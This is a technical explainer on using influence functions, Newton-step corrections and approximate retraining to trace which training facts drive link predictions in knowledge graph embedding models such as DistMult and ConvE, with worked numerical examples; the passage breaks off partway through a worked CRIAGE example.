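# Influence functions and approximate retraining for explaining predictions of embedding models

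## What does it mean for a training fact to drive a prediction?

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a model learns to represent something such as a person, a word or a film. Models that use embeddings can predict facts that were not in their training data. They keep no record of which training examples led to a given prediction, because every example has adjusted the same numbers. One way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every example usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the change instead. The best-known tool is the influence function, a formula from robust statistics that uses the slope and curvature of the training loss. For embedding models, much of this research concerns knowledge graphs.

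A knowledge graph is a collection of facts called triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In the triple (Ana, born in, Lisbon), Ana (an invented person) and Lisbon are entities, and "born in" is the relation between them. Knowledge graphs can hold billions of facts and still be missing many others. In Freebase, a general-purpose graph popular with researchers, over 70% of people have no known birthplace, as Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020) report in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*. Even among the 100,000 most frequent people, 21% had no recorded nationality when West and colleagues counted in 2014, according to *Link Prediction using Embedded Knowledge Graphs* (2016).

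Link prediction fills such holes using the facts already in the graph. Given (Ana, nationality, ?), a model should propose Portugal, and her birthplace is the obvious clue. Real models seem to use clues of this kind. *LinkLogic* (2024) presents a method that weights the facts around a prediction. For the prediction that Stephen I of Hungary was ethnically Hungarian, his birth in Esztergom got the largest weight, 0.291, and his descent from Géza of Hungary got 0.212.

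### From vectors to a score

A scoring function turns the vectors of a triple's subject, relation and object (*s*, *r* and *o*) into one number, and a higher number means a more plausible triple. Four scoring functions recur in the research on influence, and *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses all four.

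| Model | Score | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult | $\sum_i s_i r_i o_i$ | multiply position by position, then add up |
| ComplEx | $\mathrm{Re}\left(\sum_i s_i r_i \overline{o_i}\right)$ | the same with complex numbers, taking the conjugate of the object |
| ConvE | $f(s, r) \cdot o$ | a small neural network combines subject and relation; multiply the result by the object |
| TransE | $-\lVert s + r - o \rVert$ | add the relation to the subject and measure how far the sum lies from the object |

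DistMult is easy to work by hand. Suppose that training has produced these vectors in three dimensions (real models use a hundred or more):

- Ana = (2, 1, −1)
- nationality = (1, 0.5, 1)
- Portugal = (1.5, 1, −0.5)

The score of (Ana, nationality, Portugal) is then 2·1·1.5 + 1·0.5·1 + (−1)·1·(−0.5) = 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. If Brazil has the vector (1, 2, 1), it scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Norway, with the vector (−1, 2, 0.5), scores −1.5. Portugal has the highest score, so it is the model's prediction.

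The birthplace fact influenced this sum earlier, during training, and the sum itself contains no rule about birthplaces. The slope of a DistMult score with respect to the subject's vector is the position-by-position product of the other two vectors, so each training step on (Ana, born in, Lisbon) pushes Ana's vector in the direction of "born in" times "Lisbon". Steps on other people born in Lisbon push their vectors the same way. Many of those people also have Portuguese nationality in the graph, so training makes vectors like theirs score highly with Portugal, and Ana's vector ends up among them. After training, we can't tell from the three numbers in Ana's vector which fact caused which push.

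The other models differ in ways that matter for tracing a prediction back to training facts. DistMult gives (Portugal, nationality, Ana) the same score as (Ana, nationality, Portugal), 4, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Rossi and colleagues call this a flaw, but say a carefully tuned DistMult can still compete with the best models. ComplEx fixes it by using the complex conjugate of the object vector. In one dimension, with *s* = 1, *r* = *i* and *o* = *i*, the score is 1, and swapping subject and object makes it −1. TransE has trouble when many subjects share an object. If Ana plus "nationality" and Rui plus "nationality" both exactly equal Portugal, Ana and Rui must have identical vectors.

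ConvE arranges the subject and relation embeddings in a grid and passes small filters over it, much as an image-recognition network does. All entities share the filter weights, and every fact in the graph helps set them. So removing a fact can change a ConvE prediction through the filters as well as the embeddings, whereas DistMult, ComplEx and TransE have only the embeddings.

### Training and ranking

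A knowledge graph contains only facts that somebody took to be true, and a model trained only on these could score everything highly. Negative sampling adds false examples by replacing the subject or object of a true triple with another entity and treating the result as false. Some of these negatives are bound to be true because the graph is incomplete. For example, Ana may well also hold a Brazilian passport that the graph doesn't record.

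Training then adjusts the vectors to reduce a loss. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, turn the scores of the candidate objects into probabilities and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the right one:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{score of the true object})}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\text{score of } o')}$$

If (Ana, nationality, Portugal) were a training fact and the three countries were the only candidates, Portugal would have a probability of 0.88 and the loss would be 0.13. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, use binary cross-entropy, which computes a loss for each triple separately. A true triple contributes −log σ(score) and a false one −log(1 − σ(score)), where the sigmoid function σ maps a score to a value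 between 0 and 1. Portugal as a true answer then adds 0.02 to the loss, Norway as a false one 0.20, and Brazil as a false one 2.13, so the next training step would mainly lower Brazil's score. TransE originally used a third kind of loss, described by Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues (2020) in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI*, which is zero once the true triple beats the corrupted one by a fixed margin.

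To test a model, researchers hide some true facts during training, then ask for the missing object (or subject) and check the rank of the right answer among all entities. They normally filter the ranking by removing other answers known to be correct. If the graph lists two daughters for Barack Obama and the question concerns one of them, a higher score for the other does not count as a mistake. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all questions, and Hits@1 is the share of questions where the right answer ranks first. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53 and a Hits@1 of one third.

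In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) still describe embedding models as the main approach to link prediction, but the four models they tested often did not rank the right answer first. On FB15k-237, a benchmark from Freebase, all four had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) between 0.31 and 0.32. On WN18RR, a benchmark of word meanings, TransE reached only 0.19, while the other three scored between 0.41 and 0.44.

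Work on explanations uses the same metrics somewhat differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for instance, picked 100 test triples that the model already ranked first, so that MRR began at 1.00 and any fall measured the damage from removing facts. MRR needs careful interpretation here because the same total change in rank can produce different scores. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two predictions that both rank second. If both drop to third, MRR is 0.33, but if one stays second and the other drops two places to fourth, MRR is 0.38. A drop from first to second lowers a prediction's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a drop from second to third lowers it by only 0.17.

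### Four datasets

Most of the experiments on knowledge graphs use four datasets. The counts below for Nations and Kinship come from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, and those for the two larger datasets come from Rossi and colleagues. The last column is twice the number of training facts (each fact involves two entities) divided by the number of entities.

| Dataset | Content | Entities | Relations | Training facts | Facts per entity |
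|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | political relations | 14 | 56 | 1,592 | 227 |
| Kinship | family relations | 104 | 26 | 4,006 | 77 |
| WN18RR | links between word senses, from WordNet | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 4 |
| FB15k-237 | general facts, from Freebase | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 37 |

WN18RR is sparse. An average entity appears in about four training facts, so deleting one can remove a quarter of the model's information about that entity. The test set also includes 212 entities that never occur in training, so predictions about them can't be traced back to a training fact.

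FB15k-237 and WN18RR are reduced versions of older benchmarks in which many test facts were near-copies or reversals of training facts. FB15k-237 also excludes from its test data any pair of entities that are directly linked in the training data. A test prediction about Ana and Portugal would therefore have to rest on indirect evidence, such as her birthplace.

### Influence

Pezeshkpour and colleagues define the influence of a training fact as the change in the prediction's score if the fact had been absent when the model learned its embeddings. Write *G* for the training graph, *x* for the fact in question, *z* for the target prediction (the one to explain) and ψ for the score:

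$$I(x, z) = \psi_{G}(z) - \psi_{G \setminus \{x\}}(z)$$

The first term comes from the current model and the second from a model retrained without *x*, a procedure called leave-one-out retraining. Suppose that retraining without (Ana, born in, Lisbon) changes Ana's vector to (1, 1, −1) and, unrealistically, leaves everything else the same. The score for Portugal drops from 4 to 2.5, so the birthplace fact has an influence of 1.5. A negative influence would mean that the fact had been lowering the score.

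Whether a training fact counts as influential depends on the quantity measured. In the example, Portugal still comes first because Brazil's score also dropped, from 2 to 1, but Portugal's probability among the three countries fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The birthplace is therefore important when influence is measured by score or probability, but has no effect on rank. Lonardi and colleagues use rank, defining a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training facts whose removal pushes the prediction furthest down the ranking. Lawrence and colleagues allow either the score or the loss. Influence on the loss has the opposite sign, since a useful fact keeps the loss low.

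"Retraining" can also mean different things. Lawrence and colleagues always start from scratch, with the same random seeds and negative samples, so that the missing fact is the only deliberate difference between the two runs. They point out that earlier work, including that of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, continued from an already trained model. This takes less compute, but a model that starts from the old vectors may well stay closer to them than one trained from scratch would.

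Explaining the prediction by the components of the sum is accurate but not very useful. The first component contributed 3 of the 4 points for Portugal, but Bianchi and colleagues observe that the components of an embedding are not explainable themselves and are hard to name. Their order in DistMult is also arbitrary, since shuffling the positions of all the vectors in the same way leaves every score unchanged. A fact such as "Ana was born in Lisbon" means the same thing regardless of that order, and a user can check it.

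Influence describes a model and its training data, so it can't establish what is true in the world. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a drug interaction raises the score of a predicted treatment, but whether the treatment works still has to be tested in the laboratory. An influential fact also need not be a sensible reason for the prediction. *LinkLogic* gives the actor Keenan Wynn's death from pancreatic cancer a positive weight in explaining the prediction that he was Irish American, though the weight is small, 0.031 against 0.383 for his father.

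Influence has some connection with truth, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to use it to detect false facts. They took 100 facts from a graph, added one false neighbouring triple for each, retrained DistMult and guessed that the neighbour with the least estimated influence was the false one. When the false triple had a random subject but kept the original fact's relation, the guess was right 55% of the time. When the relation was random too, it was right 42% of the time. Picking a neighbour at random was right about 20% of the time. False facts therefore tend to have little influence, presumably because they fit badly with the facts around them, but in roughly half the cases another neighbour had even less estimated influence.

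### What retraining costs

The definition can be applied directly by deleting each training fact in turn, retraining and comparing the results. Lawrence and colleagues put one training run on FB15k-237 at about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Retraining once for each of the roughly 270,000 training facts would therefore take about 7.7 years. Their footnote gives the total only as "over 2 months", which is far too low for 270,000 runs. The 15 minutes may also be low, since the FB15k-237 models in their experiments went through the training data just once.

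A model trained without one fact can score any prediction, so 7.7 years of computing would give the influence of every individual fact on every prediction. Lawrence and colleagues instead count that whole time separately for each prediction to be explained. A thousand processors could do the computation in under three days. It would have to be repeated after any change to the graph or the model's settings, though, and real knowledge graphs are far larger than FB15k-237.

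The usual economy is to test only neighbouring facts, those that have something in common with the target prediction. Researchers draw the line in different places. For the target (Ana, nationality, Portugal), their rules work out as follows:

| Training fact | Pezeshkpour and colleagues: same object | Bhardwaj and colleagues: shared entity | Lawrence and colleagues: shared entity or relation |
|---|---|---|---|
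| (Lisbon, located in, Portugal) | yes | yes | yes |
| (Ana, born in, Lisbon) | no | yes | yes |
| (Ingrid, nationality, Norway) | no | no | yes |
| (Rui, born in, Lisbon) | no | no | no |

The same-object rule leaves out Ana's birthplace, the fact a person would name first. All three rules leave out Rui's birthplace, although Lisbon's vector was learned from facts like it. Lonardi and colleagues object that such limits belong to the algorithms and should not be part of the definition of an explanation. That seems right, because a fact outside the list also has an influence, though nobody has measured it.

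Even with these limits, retraining is slow. Under the widest rule, a prediction in FB15k-237 has about 5,500 neighbouring facts on average, so at 15 minutes per fact, a single explanation takes 57 days. This may be where the "2 months" came from, though Lawrence and colleagues do not say so. If only facts that share an entity with the prediction count, a prediction about two average entities has about 75 neighbours and takes 19 hours to explain. A prediction about a country such as Portugal would have many more neighbours. At 19 hours each, the 100 predictions that Bhardwaj and colleagues studied would take two and a half months, and they say retraining for every candidate requires too much computation to be practical.

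On Nations, however, Lawrence and colleagues trained a model in about a minute, so retraining once for each of the 1,592 possible deletions of a training fact would take little more than a day. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose Nations and Kinship for this reason to check their estimates against real retraining.

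## How does an influence function estimate the effect of removing a fact?

An influence function needs only the existing trained model. It treats removing a fact as gradually lowering the fact's weight in the training loss from one to zero, which shifts the learned vectors. It calculates how fast the vectors start to shift and assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few observations can move an estimate. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces them to the statisticians Jaeckel and Hampel in the 1970s, with a precursor by von Mises in the 1940s. Early applications were very small. One from 1980, for example, had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang,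 2017) applied them to neural networks and showed how to compute them for large models. Bhardwaj and colleagues then followed this approach for knowledge graph embeddings.

### The derivation

Let θ stand for all the numbers the model learns, with every entity and relation vector laid end to end. Write *L*(*x*, θ) for the loss on one training fact *x*, and *J*(θ) for the total loss over all training facts plus any regularisation (a penalty that keeps the numbers small). Ordinary training looks for the θ̂ that minimises *J*. Now take away a fraction *w* of the loss on fact *x*:

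$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \; \big[\, J(\theta) - w\,L(x,\theta) \,\big]$$

At *w* = 0 this is ordinary training, and at *w* = 1 it is training without the fact.

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each number in θ. All the slopes are zero at a minimum, so for every value of *w*

$$\nabla J(\theta(w)) - w\,\nabla L(x,\theta(w)) = 0$$

This step relies on the first assumption, that training has reached a minimum. Training runs often stop earlier. Koh and Liang show that if the model is close to a minimum, the leftover slope adds roughly the same constant to the parameter change for every fact. The estimated amounts are then inaccurate, but the order of the facts should stay the same.

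Next, write Δ for the shift θ(*w*) − θ̂. Over a short distance, the slope at the new point is about the old slope plus the curvature times the distance. The curvature of *J* is the Hessian *H*, the matrix of its second derivatives, and *H*ₓ is the part of *H* that comes from fact *x*. So

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta) + H\Delta - w\,\big[\nabla L(x,\hat\theta) + H_x\Delta\big] \approx 0$$

The first term is zero by the first assumption. The expansion also requires a loss with second derivatives, but TransE's original loss has a kink at the margin and so has no second derivative there. Koh and Liang tried a loss with the same kind of kink in a linear image classifier, and the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they smoothed the kink for the influence calculation, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.95. Bhardwaj and colleagues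 avoided the problem by training all four of their models, including TransE, with cross-entropy.

Rearranging gives (*H* − *wH*ₓ)Δ ≈ *w*∇*L*(*x*, θ̂). For a very small *w*, the term *wH*ₓ hardly matters, and the influence function drops it:

$$\Delta \approx w\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\hat\theta)$$

Inverting *H* also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. With one parameter, inverting *H* means dividing by the curvature, which is impossible if the loss is flat and gives the wrong sign if it curves downwards. Flat directions are common in embedding models. For instance, adding the same vector to every entity in TransE leaves every *s* + *r* − *o* unchanged, so without regularisation the loss is flat in that direction.

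Setting *w* = 1 gives an estimate of the effect of full removal. This estimate assumes that removing the whole fact is still a small change. Koh and Liang average the loss over *n* training examples, so removing one changes its weight by only 1/*n*, which is tiny for a large dataset. But Ana's vector depends mostly on the few facts that mention her, so removing one of them may not be a small change for that vector.

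The last step is the chain rule, which turns the change in the vectors into an estimate of the influence *I*(*x*, *z*), the drop in the target prediction's score ψ(*z*):

$$I(x,z) \;\approx\; -\,\nabla\psi(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost term, the gradient of the fact's loss, measures how strongly the fact pulls on each vector. A fact that the model fits perfectly has no pull, so its influence is zero. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples, so a pull moves the vectors further in directions where few other facts hold them in place. The gradient of the score then weights these movements by how much they affect this prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the target's loss instead of its score, which removes the minus sign. A large positive number then means that removing the fact should hurt the prediction.

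The chain rule is an approximation when several vectors change together. In the earlier example, only Ana's vector changed, and the chain rule gives the exact drop of 1.5 in Portugal's score because DistMult is linear in each vector separately. If the first number in Portugal's vector also fell from 1.5 to 1, the score would drop by 2, but the chain rule would estimate a drop of 2.5 by adding 1.5 for Ana's change and 1 for Portugal's.

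### A case with an exact answer

A one-parameter model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the embedding is a single number *e* and every fact has input 1 and label 1, so the model's output is *e* and its target is 1. The example uses squared loss, ½(*e* − 1)², instead of logistic loss because it allows an exact solution. A ridge penalty of strength 1 adds ½*e*² to the total loss and remains when a fact is removed. With *n* facts, the total loss is lowest at *e* = *n*/(*n* + 1).

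Two facts therefore give an embedding of 2/3, and retraining with one of them gives 1/2, a change of −1/6. The influence function estimates this change using only the model trained on both facts. In that model, each fact's gradient is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, and the Hessian is 3, with 1 from each fact and 1 from the penalty. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives an estimated change of −1/9, which is two thirds of the true change.

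| Facts before removal | Embedding before | Embedding after | True change | Influence function | Share of true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | −1/9 | 67% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 | −1/20 | −1/25 | 80% |
| 20 | 20/21 | 19/20 | −1/420 | −1/441 | 95% |
| 37 | 37/38 | 36/37 | −1/1,406 | −1/1,444 | 97% |

The rows for 4 and 37 facts match the average number of facts per entity in WN18RR and FB15k-237.

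The whole error comes from the dropped term *H*ₓ. The removed fact supplied 1 of the 3 units of curvature, so once it is gone only 2 units resist the change. Dividing by 2 instead of 3 gives −1/3 ÷ 2 = −1/6, the exact answer. With twenty facts, −1/21 ÷ 20 = −1/420, which is also exact. In general, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{-x} - \hat\theta \approx (H - H_x)^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\hat\theta)$$

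This is a Newton step, which fits a parabola to the loss using the slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the parabola's minimum. A squared loss is already a parabola, so the step reaches the exact minimum. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with *e*, but the correction still works well. If each fact contributes −log σ(*e*) and the penalty stays the same, removing one of two facts changes the embedding by −0.274. The plain influence function gives −0.233, and the corrected version gives −0.276.

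Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the correction to one example at a time. For logistic regression and similar models, this means multiplying the plain estimate by 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the example's own share of the curvature in its direction. With two facts in the toy model, *h* is 1/3 and the factor is 1.5. They compared predicted with actual effects of removing training examples in image, text and audio classification. The plain estimates were usually too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the actual effects. The gap grew when there were fewer examples per parameter and when regularisation was weaker. Regularisation has the same effect in the toy model, where raising the ridge penalty from 1 to 10 brings the plain estimate for two facts to 92% of the true change.

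For logistic regression with *d* parameters, *n* examples and randomly drawn Gaussian inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that when one random example is removed, the Newton step's error is typically on the order of *d*/*n*². The gap between the Newton step and the plain estimate is on the order of *d*^1.5/*n*², so the plain estimate's error is about √*d* times larger, or ten times larger with 100 parameters. These results hold up to logarithmic factors and only when *d* is far below √*n*. An entity with four facts and a vector of 200 numbers is far outside that range, so we can't use the theorem to estimate the error for embeddings.

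The plain estimate understates a fact's effect by a larger percentage when fewer other facts support the same part of the embedding, so it can rank facts in the wrong order. Suppose that one number in a vector rests on a single fact with label 1, and another rests on two facts, each with label 2.5. Removing the lone fact changes its number by −0.50, while removing one of the pair changes the other number by −0.42. The plain estimates are −0.25 and −0.28, which wrongly rank the fact from the pair above the lone fact. The estimate is therefore least reliable for predictions that few facts support, which are also the predictions that a single fact can change most.

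Bhardwaj and colleagues used the plain version. It is more practical for a large model because it uses the same Hessian for every fact, while the corrected version uses a different one each time.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

In the toy model the Hessian is a single number. A DistMult model of FB15k-237 with 200 numbers per vector has about 3 million parameters, so its Hessian has nearly nine trillion entries and would need about 35 terabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid both problems by never building the matrix.

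The estimate relies on multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which does not require computing the Hessian itself. The product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*. For a single example, a program can compute it exactly in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Bhardwaj and colleagues also save time by first multiplying the inverse Hessian by the target's gradient, which they do only once per target. Scoring each neighbouring fact then takes one gradient and one dot product. Neither shortcut reduces accuracy.

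What remains is to find *H*⁻¹*v* using only products of the form *Hv*. One option is conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, but each step has to go through all the training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed as a faster way to train models. LiSSA replaces the inverse with a series:

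$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + (I-H)^3 + \dots$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. LiSSA adds up the series by starting with *u*₀ = *v* and repeating *u*ₜ = *v* + (*I* − *H*)*u*ₜ₋₁. At each step, it replaces the full *H* with the curvature of a random training example or small batch.

The series converges only if the curvature is small enough. In the toy model with two facts, *H* = 3, and starting from 1 the recursion gives −1, 3, −5 and so on, without converging. Multiplying the Hessian by 0.25 reduces it to 0.75, and the recursion then gives 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328. Multiplying these results by 0.25 gives 0.313, 0.328 and 0.332, which approach the correct inverse, 1/3. In a real model the largest curvature is usually unknown, so the scaling factor also has to be tuned.

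Stopping the series early makes the estimate less accurate, mostly in directions with little curvature. After 100 steps, the series has essentially converged in a direction with a (scaled) curvature of 0.5, but in one with a curvature of 0.001 it has reached only about a tenth of the true inverse. Low curvature means that few facts hold the vectors in place, so stopping early tends to understate the same effects that leaving out the curvature correction does. If the largest curvature is a thousand times the smallest, the formula that Agarwal and colleagues give requires about 16,600 steps for its theoretical guarantee. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, say that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations in practice.

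Random sampling adds a second error. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show that larger batches reduce this error but more steps do not remove it, and that LiSSA may not converge if the batches are too small. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, they recommend batches of at least 100 images. With batches of 10, the estimates settled more slowly, even after averaging ten runs. But Koh and Liang needed only one image per step for a linear classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images. Ten runs of 5,000 steps gave estimates that closely matched retraining, and even a single run identified the most influential images.

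Sampling is harder in a knowledge graph because a random fact seldom mentions the entity in question. Other facts can still affect the entity's vector when training uses the entity as a false answer, but they carry less specific information about it.

For DistMult, Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about 4,750 seconds to find the most influential facts for 100 predictions, or 48 seconds per prediction. Retraining for every neighbour of one average prediction in FB15k-237 would take about 19 hours, as estimated earlier. Bhardwaj and colleagues say their method takes one training epoch (one pass over the data) per prediction, but the total time was almost identical on WN18RR and FB15k-237, which has three times as many training facts, so they probably used a fixed number of steps.

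### Damping

Embedding models multiply learned numbers together, so the curvature of their loss can be zero or negative in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every number on the Hessian's diagonal, raising the curvature by λ in every direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues tuned λ to make all the curvatures positive.

Damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, so it shrinks the estimated changes. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a neural network, the estimate shrinks by 1% in a direction with a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.01 it shrinks by half, and at 0.001 it shrinks to one eleventh. In the toy model with two facts, a λ of 1 would change the estimate from −1/9 to −1/12, which is half of the true change.

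Too little damping can instead inflate the estimate in some directions. If the curvature in a direction is −0.50, a λ of 0.51 raises it to only 0.01, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies any pull in that direction by 100. Klochkov and Liu point out that the negative curvatures in neural networks are not always small, so a modest λ may not even make the matrix invertible. A larger λ also helps LiSSA converge in fewer steps, so it can be tempting to choose one for speed.

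The choice of λ can greatly change the results. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well influence estimates predicted the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. In one test with conjugate gradients, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. The best settings varied between datasets and models, and finding them normally requires retraining many times, which influence functions are meant to avoid. The paper proposes a way to choose λ without retraining and tests it on image and text models.

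Another way to deal with negative curvature is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the terms that can make the curvature negative. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested this and several cruder approximations on small networks that classify handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times for each setting. More faithful approximations generally gave better influence estimates. After 10 epochs of training, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the drop in estimate quality from the exact Hessian to the crudest approximation. After 1,000 epochs it accounted for 5%, so the terms it leaves out matter most when a model is far from a minimum.

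Even rough estimates can be useful. Koh and Liang set λ to 0.01 for a network that had not converged and had negative curvatures, yet the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential training images. The test was fairly easy, though, because they continued training from the existing parameters after each removal instead of starting from scratch.

As λ grows, the Hessian has less effect, and the ranking of facts approaches the one given by a much simpler score, the dot product of the target's gradient and the fact's gradient. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed this score for the same 100 DistMult predictions in 7 seconds on WN18RR and 109 seconds on FB15k-237. In their deletion tests, it did about as well as the influence function.

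## How can the calculation be confined to one embedding?

Training facts and predictions with Portugal as their object both directly involve Portugal's vector. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore estimate how removing such a fact would move that vector while every other vector stays fixed. The Hessian then covers a single embedding instead of the whole model. They call the method CRIAGE, short for Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits. The same restriction makes influence estimates practical for GloVe, a word embedding model.

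### Which facts count

For the target (Ana, nationality, Portugal), CRIAGE compares the training facts that have Portugal as their object and selects the one whose removal should lower the target's score most. The fact (Portugal, borders, Spain) is not a candidate because Portugal is its subject. An average entity is the object of about 19 training facts in FB15k-237 and about two in WN18RR, so a program can check every candidate.

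An example from Pezeshkpour and colleagues shows how much this rule restricts the result in advance. Their graph excerpt contains two facts, that Ferdinand Maria was married to Princess Henriette and that he had a child, Violante Bavaria. The model predicts that Henriette was also Violante's parent, and CRIAGE identifies the fact that Ferdinand Maria was Violante's parent as the most influential. The marriage seems just as necessary to the inference, but CRIAGE could not select it because Violante is not the object of that fact.

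The same applies to the rules they extracted from CRIAGE's choices on YAGO3-10, a graph with about a million training facts. One rule for DistMult is that a person who plays for a club located in a certain place was born in that place. The influential fact in this pattern is always the club's location. CRIAGE could not have ranked the player's membership of the club first, however influential it really was.

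### The derivation

In DistMult and ConvE, the score is a dot product between the object's vector *o* and a vector that encodes the subject and relation together. This second vector is *b* for the target and *a* for the fact to remove. DistMult computes it by multiplying the subject and relation vectors position by position, so with the numbers used earlier, (Ana, nationality) has *b* = (2, 0.5, −1). In ConvE, it is the output of the neural network.

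If *o* changes to a new vector *ō* and everything else stays fixed, the target's score changes by exactly *b* · (*ō* − *o*), so the only approximation is in estimating *ō*.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the fact to be removed, so *p* = σ(*a* · *o*). The fact's loss is −log *p*, and its gradient and curvature with respect to the object's vector are

$$\nabla_o L = -(1-p)\,a, \qquad \nabla^2_o L = p(1-p)\,a a^{\top}$$

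Training moves against the gradient, so the fact pulls *o* in the direction of *a* with strength 1 − *p*. At a minimum, all the pulls on *o* cancel out. Removing the fact leaves a pull of the same size in the opposite direction, and the remaining facts resist it with their own curvature, which is the object's Hessian block *H*ₒ minus the curvature of the removed fact. A Newton step then gives the influence, or the drop in the target's score:

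$$I \approx (1-p)\; b^{\top}\big(H_o - p(1-p)\,a a^{\top}\big)^{-1} a$$

Two signs in the CRIAGE paper need care, one in the loss and one in the removal formula. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the loss from *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017), which introduced ConvE. That paper puts a minus sign in front of the logarithms, but equation 1 of the CRIAGE paper leaves it out. Minimising the equation as printed would favour bad predictions. A true fact with a probability of 0.8 would contribute −0.22, and lowering its probability to 0.1 would reduce this to −2.30. The gradient in the CRIAGE paper's main derivation matches the loss with the minus sign, so the omission looks like a misprint and does not affect the result. The sign in the removal formula does affect the result, as the worked example below shows.

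With all other vectors frozen, finding *o* is a logistic regression in which the encoded subject–relation pairs are the inputs, the labels mark which facts are true, and the object's vector holds the weights. Logistic loss is convex, so the object's block of the Hessian avoids the negative curvature that causes problems in the full Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins also credit the statistician Pregibon with observing in 1981 that the Newton step is remarkably accurate for removing one example from a logistic regression. In ConvE, though, this argument applies to an entity only as an object, because a subject's vector passes through the network.

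Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the block is positive definite in practice, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction and the block has an inverse. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the published code on ConvE and got an error because the block had no inverse. They suggest different training settings might help, but know of no systematic way to choose them. A logistic loss can be flat in some directions. For example, four facts can supply curvature in at most four directions of a 200-dimensional embedding, so the rest has to come from false examples or regularisation. ConvE's network also ends in a step that sets negative outputs to zero, and if one output were zero for every pair, the corresponding number in the object's embedding would have no effect on any score. Damping would make the block invertible.

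### The saving

For DistMult on FB15k-237, the full Hessian covers 3 million parameters and would take up 35 terabytes. The block for Portugal that replaces it has 200 × 200 = 40,000 numbers and fits into 160 kilobytes. Storing a block for every entity would take about 2.3 gigabytes. Inverting one block takes roughly three trillion times less work than inverting the full Hessian.

The memory saving is even larger for ConvE. Dettmers and colleagues report that their 200-dimensional model has 5.05 million parameters, about 2 million of them in the shared network. The full Hessian would need about 100 terabytes, while the object's block stays the same size.

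Pezeshkpour and colleagues timed CRIAGE and the full influence function on random pieces of the Kinship graph. The full version's running time grew with the square of the number of entities, while CRIAGE's hardly changed. The full version also ran out of memory above 10 dimensions. The matrix itself probably wasn't the cause, since for all of Kinship at 10 dimensions it has 1.7 million entries, or about 7 megabytes. Presumably their software used far more memory while computing it. They concluded that influence functions were infeasible for real graphs, but Bhardwaj and colleagues later ran them on FB15k-237 without building the matrix. CRIAGE has an advantage over that approach because it can invert its small matrix directly, without a long series of random samples.

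### A worked example

Suppose the object's vector has two numbers and its Hessian block is

$$H_o = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fact to remove has *a* = (1, 0) and a probability of 0.8, and the target has *b* = (1, 1). The fact's pull is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, all of it on the first number. Its curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, also in the first direction only. The second number stays where it is, so the drop in the target's score is simply 0.2 divided by the curvature in the first direction. There are three candidates for that curvature:

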